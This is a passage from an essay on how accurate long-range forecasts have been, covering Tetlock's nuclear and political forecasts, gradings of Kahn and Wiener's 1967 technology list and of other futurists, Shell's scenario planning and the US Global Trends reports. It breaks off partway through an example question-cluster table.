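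Averaging also reduced ordinary errors. When the researchers combined the answers of randomly drawn groups of forecasters, larger groups generally did better, though each extra person helped less than the last. The gain was largest over 25 years, and the combined forecasts beat most of the individuals in the group. A simple average worked best over 25 years. Over 5 and 10 years, a more elaborate method that gave weight to how far each person had moved from the base rate did better, probably because people still had useful information that others lacked. However, that method had an unfair advantage because the researchers supplied it with the true base rates.

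### Rescoring other versions of history

Iran hadn't declared a bomb by 2022 but easily might have, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if it had, to see whether the specialists had just been lucky. The specialists' edge over generalists grew slightly, from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.43, because they had given Iran a higher chance than the generalists had. When the researchers also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having bombs, everyone's scores got much worse and the edge shrank to 0.36. They rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had become independent, and specialists still had no advantage.

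The scores for the nuclear-war forecasts depended far more on a single event. Specialists scored better than generalists because they had thought war less likely. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. The absence of a war does not show that the specialists were right. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one.

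### What sceptics can still say

The evidence on nuclear weapons comes from only three countries, and Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of new nuclear powers, with false alarms in only 4% of other cases. But the answer was yes to only one five-year question, the one about Pakistan in 1997, so the 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists gave Pakistan a probability of at least 30%.

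The main statistical test has a similar weakness. It treats 42 questions over three periods as 126 separate cases, so Pakistan's nuclear tests count several times. The result is therefore less certain than the test suggests. The specialists could also have been right about South Asia and North Korea for reasons that won't help them forecast what happens in the next country.

Sceptics can also say that the questions were too easy. Anyone could rule out Sweden, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that specialists' knowledge would have been worth almost nothing if every country had been as hard to judge as Iran. They reply that the specialists still did better on just the three countries that got the bomb. That is a poor test by itself, because someone who predicted a bomb for every country would get a perfect score. The low forecasts for Taiwan and Saudi Arabia are better evidence, since they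 show that the specialists weren't simply more alarmed.

The researchers admit most of this. They had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a bad scale, and they gave forecasters about a minute per country. For a future study they propose that sceptics and optimists take turns choosing questions and say beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds. This would be much more convincing than their attempt to extend the results to a century by fitting a curve to three time periods. On that curve, specialists on weapons still do better than someone who always says 50%, but this is very easy to do when the events are rare.

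Another objection to any yes-or-no forecast is that it ignores the size of the event. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, point out that a "war" may kill 200 people or a million. Suppose two regions each have a 10% chance of a war with more than 1,000 deaths, and the chance that such a war exceeds a larger toll is (1,000 ÷ toll)^α. If α is 3 in the first region, these wars kill 1,500 people on average. If it is 1.1 in the second, they kill 11,000. A forecaster who correctly says 10% for both misses that expected deaths are about seven times as high in the second region. Taleb and his co-authors estimate that α for wars is well below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite.

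This is a serious problem for the nuclear-war question, where one warhead used on a warship counts the same as thousands used on cities. It matters less for the question about new nuclear powers, because most governments want to know about the event itself.

Responding to an earlier version of this criticism in *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) conceded that better forecasting methods may help less and less as events get rarer. But they argued that nobody can avoid judging probabilities, because if we had no idea which disasters were too unlikely to worry about, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

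Taleb and his co-authors also asked whether any military decision would change if a forecaster refined the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Few would, since the change matters only to someone whose decision threshold lies between 15% and 17%. But specialists and generalists differed by twenty points on Pakistan, and a gap that large could change many more decisions.

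## Technology forecasts for the year 2000

Tetlock and colleagues worded their questions so that people would later agree on the answers. Technology forecasters have rarely been as careful. Their best-known list appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Kahn was already known as a nuclear strategist, and the book made him the leading figure in futurology. The list contained 100 technical innovations that he and Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

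Some items were clear. "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" had plainly arrived by 2000. Others were so broad that they could hardly fail. A new kind of exercise class would be enough to fulfil "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

The verdict on other items depends on how literally the grader reads them. One item predicted "multiple applications for lasers and masers" and listed eight, from measuring and welding to power transmission and weapons. Judges later rated it among the four best predictions on the list, although nobody was routinely using lasers to transmit power or destroy missiles in 2000. Another item predicted the use of nuclear explosives for mining, excavation or several other purposes, and the judges rated it among the four worst. Yet the Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between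 1965 and 1988, including some to break up ore and dig part of a canal. A strictly literal grader would reverse both verdicts, but the judges probably asked the more sensible question of whether the technology had become important.

### Grading the list

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) recruited eight experts from industry and universities to grade each of Kahn and Wiener's predictions from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 something that hadn't happened yet but might. A 5, the worst grade, was for predictions that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% were accurate by this standard.

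This rule could be very strict. If seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed. But four 1s and four 3s average exactly 2, so an item could pass even when half the judges thought it hadn't happened. The scale mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was.

The result still seems fairly robust. The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low figure and graded the 100 items himself, trying to be tough. He found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Giving full credit for near misses would have raised the score to 74%.

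Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been, which was hard to establish. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that 90 to 95% of the innovations would happen, or that 90 to 95% of them had a "great likelihood" of happening, which could be as low as 65% each.

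Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener must have given each one a chance above 83%.

On either reading they were overconfident. If they gave every item 90% and 45% of them happened, their Brier score would be

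0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Even at 65% per item, the score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50%. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with a list of innovations described as very likely.

### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

The list is one of the easier cases to grade. Muehlhauser searched more widely in 2019 and concluded that he could learn very little from past long-range forecasts. His conclusion is the sceptic's strongest historical evidence, because people had been publishing such forecasts for decades, some with large budgets, and a researcher could still hardly tell whether they had been any good.

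Some forecasts for 2000 were hard to judge because their wording was imprecise. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but they didn't say whether a machine that could only play chess would qualify. Other forecasts were clear but hard to check. One 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources didn't give a count for that year.

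Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words like "possibly", so nobody could check their calibration. Researchers could ask several people to infer the missing probabilities from the text, as Lehner and colleagues did with intelligence reports, but Muehlhauser wanted more tests of that method before relying on it.

The forecasts rarely had a baseline for judging how difficult the predictions were. Nobody in 1967 asked a group of well-informed people how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was. A 45% success rate shows considerable insight if such a group would have given the items an average probability of 10%, but poor selection if it would have given them 60%.

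The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one who wrote or funded the most prominent studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

Some long-range forecasts were precise, and they show a weakness in grading forecasts as simply right or wrong. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true number was about 6.1 billion, so a strict grader would mark the forecast wrong, but it was close enough to be useful for planning food supplies or schools.

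Muehlhauser's findings show that the historical record is too poor to establish whether the forecasters had considerable skill or none. Tetlock's study of 25-year political forecasts, published four years later, avoided most of these problems and found some skill.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought the record was good enough to support a more hopeful conclusion. He asked whether people should dismiss forecasts about advanced AI on the grounds that futurists are always wrong. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) covers predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose writers who had become famous for their stories to avoid picking people known for having been right.

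Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, which collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and searched it for predictions. All the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Arb's graders put each one into one of three categories: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. Karnofsky left out the third category when he calculated success rates. The final column below counts those predictions as failures.

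| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous ones | Success rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

One of the more impressive successes was Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, which did not happen.

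To make up for the missing baseline, Arb's graders rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a "prescient" prediction with no trend to support it. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. These ratings are better than no measure of difficulty, but the graders knew what had happened since. Hindsight may have lowered the ratings of correct predictions by making them look obvious. It may also have lowered the ratings of incorrect ones, since few people would call a failed prediction prescient.

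Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were difficult, dated and purely about technology, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous.

Karnofsky thought that Asimov looked impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. He argued that people who make interesting predictions about the distant future often get 40 to 50% of them right, but that some look foolish because they present their predictions as near-certainties. Their overconfidence doesn't prove that they knew nothing. For the same reason, Kahn and Wiener's 90 to 95% confidence isn't a good reason to dismiss them, though this leaves open how much they did know.

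### Lenient and strict graders

A few months later, the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), which covers the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, at 10%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu couldn't properly score John Naisbitt or Alvin Toffler, two of the most popular futurists of their time, because their predictions were too vague.

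Part of the gap between 10% and Karnofsky's 44% is due to what each grader counted as a prediction. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" the author's statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Luu would have left this out, because it is compatible with any outcome. He also did not score predictions that a trend already under way would become somewhat bigger or more important. He counted near misses as misses and read predictions as written, without giving credit for the general idea.

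The same grader can give the same predictions very different scores by changing the grading standard. Luu graded nine predictions about computing that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading. When Luu gave credit for getting the direction right, as many people do when they grade futurists, Yegge got between 7 and 8.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the ratings are combined. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong published volunteers' ratings of 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Luu objected that volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip, so these totals don't show what share of the predictions came true. He instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, which made 3 of the 105 "true" and 32 (30%) "false". Both shares are lower than among the individual ratings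 because averaging pulls results towards the middle.

Stricter grading can't explain the whole gap between Karnofsky and Luu, though. Arb found 171 correct predictions by the three novelists, and 287 that were wrong, ambiguous or near misses. To bring the success rate down to 10%, a strict grader would have to throw out about 139 of the 171 as too vague or too obvious to count. Luu accepted that the novelists would still score well above his futurists. Apart from Kurzweil, he and Karnofsky graded different people, and the novelists may have been better.

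Forecasters also tend to grade their own predictions generously. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, while Luu got his 7% by checking the list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support that claim.

A computer could at least apply the same standard to everyone. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used o1, a 2024 OpenAI language model, to extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten that matched predictions in Arb's list, it gave seven the same grade as Arb, and it generally graded more harshly. Spicer expected about 90% agreement if he gave the model more examples of Arb's grading. Grading would then be consistent and take less work, but someone would still have to choose whether to show the model Arb's examples or Luu's.

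Someone deciding whether to rely on a futurist's next dated prediction needs the strict figure, since a near miss could cost her money. The lenient figure is enough for judging whether a futurist has a good sense of where technology is heading, provided that vague statements don't count as successes.

### Whether and when

Larger studies give a better idea of which forecasts do well. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accuracy depended on any of nine features of a forecast, such as its method, its field or where it was published. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and shorter-range forecasts more accurate than longer-range ones.

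Experts' forecasts eventually came true most often, but quantitative methods were better at predicting the date. An expert's forecast that something will happen may therefore deserve more trust than the predicted year. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This contradicts a common impression, repeated in the online post *Futurism’s Track Record*, that futurists are good at judging what is technically possible but often expect it too soon.

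The researchers began the project with 310 checkable forecasts and later expanded it for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and reached a verdict on 1,055, fewer than half of those extracted. Nobody knows whether the rest were equally good. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing.

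Muehlhauser didn't find the study's model of random guessing convincing. A random guess is easy to define when a question offers three possible answers, but not when a forecaster could have named any technology and any year. He paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to verify at least 400 of them. He found the follow-up hard to learn from too.

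Kott and Perconti (2018) were more positive in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They judged the accuracy of 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 to be "respectably high", though they graded the forecasts two years before they came due. Karnofsky quotes overall success rates of 76% and 37% from two other studies that Muehlhauser found, and says that neither figure means much unless you know how difficult the predictions were.

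### Was it useful to be right about computing?

When Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's predictions into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the others, which included defence, health, transport and materials. He attributed this to long-running trends in computing. Computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, and continued to do so.

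The wording of the forecasts may also have helped. A prediction that something will happen by 2000 still comes true if it happens in 1980, so this wording favours forecasters who underestimate progress over those who overestimate it. The economist John Kay pointed out that someone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have expected too much from transport, medicines and new materials, and too little only from electronics. Kahn and Wiener could therefore have scored well on "pervasive business use of computers" without foreseeing how far or how fast computers would spread.

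Knowing in advance that the computing forecasts were more likely to come true would have been valuable. Suppose preparing for an innovation costs 60 and is worth 100 if the innovation arrives by 2000 and nothing otherwise. Someone who prepared only for the computing items, 80% of which arrived, would gain an average of 20 per item, while someone who prepared for all 100 items, 45% of which arrived, would lose an average of 15 per item.

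Readers couldn't tell from the list of 100 items that computing would change more than other fields, because Kahn and Wiener called human hibernation and business computers equally "very likely". That coarser forecast would have helped an investor more than the list did. The useful information was in the price trends, which anyone could have looked up.

When a technology arrives later than forecast, the delay matters less for some decisions than for others. A university that started teaching computer science ten years early would still have trained useful graduates, whereas a company that borrowed money to sell a product ten years early would probably have gone bankrupt. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a technology forecast doesn't strictly have to be accurate to succeed, and that a better test is whether people can act on it.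 This test is risky because people can also act on a bad forecast.

A forecaster can be right about a trend but wrong about its consequences. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. They bought mobile phones instead. A reader might have done well by investing in communications generally, but not by investing in extra phone sockets.

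Luu's best example of a useful imprecise forecast comes from Microsoft in the 1990s. Bill Gates and his colleagues wrote internal memos predicting that web browsers would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and could matter more than any operating system. The memos gave no dates, so Luu couldn't score them as he had scored the futurists' predictions, but he thought they were uncannily accurate. He credited the executives' detailed knowledge of the technology, which the futurists lacked. He also admitted choosing the memos from memory because they had turned out well. Steve Ballmer, a later Microsoft chief executive, had information just as good but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

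## Scenario planning at Shell and in the US government

Shell's planners, like Gates and his colleagues, are famous for predicting a big change without being able to say exactly when it would happen. In the early 1970s they told the company's managers that oil-producing countries would soon hold back supply and raise prices. In October 1973 Arab producers began an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled within months. The story helped make scenario planning popular, but it is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds.

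### How a scenario exercise runs

A scenario exercise starts with a decision that somebody has to make. For an oil company in 1972, this might have been whether to build another refinery, which typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off. The planners would have had to look at least that far ahead.

Next, they separate what is nearly fixed from what is uncertain. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario planning, compared the fixed part to heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict that floods will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain.

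To find the equivalent for oil, Wack's team looked at how much oil each exporting country had and how much income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, while Indonesia had a large population and many uses for money but too little oil. No exporter had both the oil and the motive to keep raising output as fast as customers wanted. The team concluded that producers would almost certainly limit supply, but that it was uncertain when they would do so and how everyone else would react.

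The planners then write several contrasting futures. The British government's quick method is to combine two possible outcomes for each of two uncertainties, which gives four futures. Wack tried this at Shell's French company in 1970, with the supply of natural gas and the openness of France's oil market as the uncertainties. He was disappointed because the four futures suggested obvious and conflicting strategies and didn't help managers choose between them. He came to prefer scenarios based on a study of what each country and company wanted to do and could do.

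After that, managers test their plans against each future. Shell asked its larger operating companies to check their strategies against two scenarios in which the oil supply was disrupted and one in which the world muddled through. In 1973 Wack's team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

Finally, the planners choose signs that would show which scenario is starting to happen. For an oil company in 1972, one sign might have been a major exporter limiting its own production. Without such signs, managers may prepare for four scenarios and not notice which one is occurring.

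### What Shell expected before the oil shock

Wack's articles give the reasoning behind the scenarios but few of the prices. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, gives some of them. Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, just after the shock, and later reviewed the planners' internal reports.

| Date | Type of document | What Shell's planners wrote |
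|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Probabilistic forecast | Oil would cost at most $2.75 a barrel by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985 |
| 1971 | Four scenarios | Producers would raise their taxes on oil in 1975, tripling them in one scenario |
| January 1973 | Six scenarios | Three included a disruption before 1980, and the highest price was $6.15 |
| May 1973 | One scenario | An oil crisis could threaten the industrial world, though this was "an extreme assumption" |

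The four scenarios of 1971 had little effect on Shell's senior managers, who couldn't see what to do with them. The next six scenarios were divided into two families. In the A family, oil supply ran short around 1975, when the oil companies' agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation. These scenarios differed in whether the shortage was solved by markets, by governments or not at all. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil.

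Wack's team wrote the B scenarios mainly to show managers how unlikely their usual expectations were. One of them depended on three "miracles". Explorers had to find enough oil in every region at once, producers had to sell it as fast as customers wanted it, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were three such regions and their chances were independent, the chance of the first miracle alone was 0.3³, or 2.7%.

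By 1973 the team had dropped the B family and treated a disruption as certain. Wack wrote that they did not know how soon it would come or how high prices would go, but that "we knew it would happen". This was a forecast, and the famous success depends on it. If the planners had presented all six scenarios as equally worth considering, it would have been much less impressive that one family resembled what happened.

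The forecast was coarse but risky in Popper and Meehl's sense, since Shell's own forecasters had ruled out anything like it two years earlier. It was right about the direction of prices and about the reason, which was political rather than geological. But the embargo came about two years earlier than the A scenarios had assumed, and the forecast's top price of $6.15 was about half of what oil soon cost. Jefferson came closer before he joined Shell, when he told its chairman to expect $10 to $12.

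The contrast with the 1971 forecast supports Hayek's preference for a rough but correct outline over a precise number that is wrong. But the number was wrong partly because the forecasters set its upper limit far too low, as overconfident people often do. A forecast of "probably under $3, with a 10% chance of more than $6" would still have used numbers and been much more useful.

### What managers did differently

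According to Shell's official account, the scenarios prepared the company for the crisis. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision-makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

Wack himself was less positive about the scenarios' effect before the embargo. He estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations. The rest found them interesting and carried on as before. He then tried to change how managers saw the world. He told those who produced oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and those who refined and sold it that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. Even so, he wrote that it took the events of October 1973 to convince the managers who still had doubts, and by then the crisis was public knowledge.

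The clearest example of a changed decision concerns refineries. According to Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning*, Shell's refinery coordinator, Jan Choufoer, used the scenarios to win support for equipment that turns heavy fuels into light ones. The planners had reasoned that power stations could switch from heavy fuel oil to coal or nuclear energy if oil became expensive, but that motorists had no alternative to petrol. Shell reportedly made large profits from the policy.

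Another decision, to invest in nuclear power, went badly. In the early scenarios, expensive oil made coal and nuclear power more attractive, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new type of reactor. Shell left the business in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning at the time of the purchase, later said that the scenario work had led directly to the investments in coal and nuclear energy. Anyone who credits the scenarios with the refinery decision should therefore also hold them responsible for the reactor investment.

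Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that business journalists and consultants created the scenarios' legendary reputation later, and that their link to Shell's strategy or profits is questionable. Fosbrook adds that Jefferson and two other former insiders, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, regard it as an urban legend that scenarios let Shell anticipate the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, accepts much of this but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company.

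Turnbull also found that the scenarios influenced the British government. Wack and his colleagues visited the governments of oil-consuming countries to warn them, and Shell urged them to save energy because it feared that a shortage would lead governments to take control of the industry. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, treats the scenarios largely as tools of influence, which Shell used to present multinational oil companies as part of the solution. A government reading such a scenario should allow for the company's interests, as with a forecast from any other interested party.

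### Why one company's success proves little

Even if the scenarios did everything Shell says they did, one success would be poor evidence for the method. Suppose a company with useful scenarios comes through a crisis better than its rivals 60% of the time, and a company with useless ones does so 50% of the time. A single success would then multiply the odds that a company's scenarios are useful by 60/50, or 1.2.

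Even this is too generous, because people tell Shell's story only after seeing that Shell did well. If 20 companies had used worthless scenarios and each had an even chance of beating its rivals, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5²⁰, or more than 99.999%, so business writers would almost certainly have had a success to write about.

Shell's rivals are a better comparison, and some of them also foresaw supply problems. According to Andersson, BP foresaw in a 1967 study that OPEC, the exporting countries' cartel, might restrict supply, and Turnbull reports that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. Foreseeing the problem therefore didn't require Shell's method. Fosbrook's counterexample is General Electric, which was experimenting with scenarios by 1967 but lost a lot of market share in the 1980s. Neither General Electric's losses nor Shell's success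 shows whether scenarios work.

Shell's later experience was mixed. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and that the company nearly closed the scenario operation at least three times. They also cite a survey of 77 large companies, which found that formal work on the future helped the companies notice and interpret change. But a survey can't show what the same companies would have done without that work. Researchers need controlled experiments to test that, and they have run some on how scenarios affect people's judgement.

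### The Global Trends reports

The US intelligence agencies produced their own scenarios for more than two decades. Starting in 1997, the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years, every four or five years. The council consulted experts in many countries and gave the report to each new or returning president.

The council thought long-term predictions would be meaningless, so it left them out of these reports. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early version of their rounding study, quotes a defence of this policy by Thomas Fingar, a former chair of the council. Fingar wrote that prediction "is not – and should not be – the goal of strategic analysis". He argued that analysts should instead identify the most important developments, what drives them, where they seem to be heading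 and what would signal a change of direction.

In practice the reports included some predictions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the series for the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2012, and The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reprinted part of their article. One of their examples is the 1997 report's prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. This was clear and came true, but it was also fairly safe, since Saddam was already 60 and had many enemies. Their other example is a later edition's prediction of a "multipolar" world by 2025. Nobody can score this without first deciding how much power, and of what kind, a country needs to count as a pole.

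Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. (Tetlock's later 25-year results were somewhat more encouraging.) They still wanted the council to give explicit, testable probabilities, because even small improvements could matter a lot to national security. They also complained, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, that the council nearly always treated "the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future".

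This criticism is damaging because a scenario exercise is meant to get people away from the conventional wisdom. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council in 2015, partly agreed. He wrote for SMA, a US military research programme, that *Global Trends 2015* had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on projecting trends in straight lines. The report was written in the late 1990s, when globalisation looked healthy, so it predicted more globalisation.

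Terrorism is an example of what this approach can miss. One edition published before September 2001 discussed attacks on American facilities abroad, but not al-Qaeda or an attack on US soil. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that the authors had noticed a clear trend towards more dangerous non-state groups, but that "there wasn't enough imagination" to foresee something like the September 11 attacks. Asking for probabilities would not have solved this, because forecasters can only give probabilities for events that somebody has thought to ask about.

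Defenders of the series judge it by whether it widened its readers' thinking. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. Horowitz and Tetlock also accepted that producing the reports had value, even if the reports hardly improved anyone's knowledge of the future.

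The pandemic example supports the defenders less than it seems to. Almost any long list of dangers will include a pandemic, so including one is little evidence of foresight. A more demanding test is whether officials prepared better because they had read about the danger. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021), in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, blame the government for failing to prepare for the coronavirus despite signs that a pandemic was likely. The reports may still have helped a few officials react faster, but nobody has measured this.

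The series ended in 2025. On 20 August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office (ODNI). Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the reorganisation would leave the office with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February. The units she closed included the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused officials of using the group to push "a partisan political agenda", and said that Gabbard's team had found that a draft of the 2025 edition violated professional standards. Gabbard didn't publish the draft, so *Global Trends 2040*, from 2021, was the last edition.

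The agencies still publish an annual threat assessment, but it doesn't replace the series. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the year ahead. Gabbard has since left ODNI, and in October Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported that the office was reorganising its analysis again.

A record of scored forecasts would have given both sides of the argument over political bias something to examine, though it wouldn't have settled the argument. If the council had been exaggerating certain dangers for political reasons, its probabilities for those dangers should have been too high over the years. Because the council had avoided checkable predictions, neither its defenders nor its critics had such a record to cite.

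### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Shell's planners refused to assign probabilities partly for practical reasons and partly because, they argued, nobody can list every possible future. Wilkinson and Kupers trace this refusal to the start of the method. Herman Kahn and other Americans judged how likely their scenarios were, while French planners concentrated on which future people should want. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland rejected both approaches and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

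One of their reasons was that managers look for a best guess and then stop thinking about the alternatives. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to pick the middle one, so from 1989 the planners usually wrote two. Adding probabilities would make this worse if managers ignored every scenario marked "10%". Wilkinson and Kupers also argue that a story helps people discuss awkward subjects because nobody has to be for or against it. A manager might resent being told that her division has a 70% chance of shrinking, but be willing to discuss a story in which it does.

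Wack also objected that forecasts fail just when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. This is a good argument against planning for a single number but not against using probabilities, because a forecaster who expected growth of 2.1% could also have given a 20% chance of a recession, and a company could have prepared for one.

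Planners can't avoid probabilities altogether, because whether to spend money preparing for a scenario depends on how likely it is. Suppose that upgrading a refinery will gain a company 60 if there is an oil shock within five years and lose it 20 if there isn't. The upgrade is worthwhile on average if the chance of a shock is above 20/(60 + 20), or 25%. The company can get the 60 and the 20 from its scenarios, but it has to judge separately whether the chance is above 25%.

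Planners would still need to judge probabilities if they chose the option the company might regret least. If the company doesn't upgrade and there is a shock, it misses a gain of 60. If it upgrades and there is no shock, it loses only 20, so under this rule it should upgrade. The rule is attractive when nobody has any idea how likely a shock is. But the company would also have to upgrade when the chance is 1%, and it would then lose an average of 19.2. To avoid this, planners have to judge which scenarios are too unlikely to include, as Wack did with his three miracles.

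Policymakers have also asked for probabilities. Ciocca and colleagues quote Henry Kissinger, who said in 1973 that policymaking meant making complicated bets about the future, and that he would like estimates of "the relevant betting odds". The planners are probably right that numbers can end a discussion too early, so a sensible compromise is for managers to explore the scenarios first and see the probabilities only when they have to choose.

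### Question clusters

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Tetlock and the political scientist Peter Scoblic propose combining scenarios with judgements about how likely each one is (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021). Planners imagine several distant futures, then work backwards to a question cluster, a set of short-term, checkable questions whose answers would suggest which future is on its way. Forecasters answer the questions with probabilities.

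Scenario planners and forecasters make up for each other's weaknesses. The planners can think of things that nobody would otherwise have asked about, such as an attack by al-Qaeda, while the forecasters have to commit to answers that can turn out wrong.

Here is a small cluster with invented numbers. The scenario is that by 2040, trade between the United States and China has fallen below a fifth of its 2025 value, after inflation. Suppose that planners start by giving this trade split a probability of 20%. They choose three questions that anyone will be able to answer at the end of 2028, and estimate how likely a "yes" is if the split is coming and if it isn't:

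| Question | "Yes" if the split is coming | "Yes" if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Likelihood ratio of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are average US tariffs on Chinese goods higher than in 2026? | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
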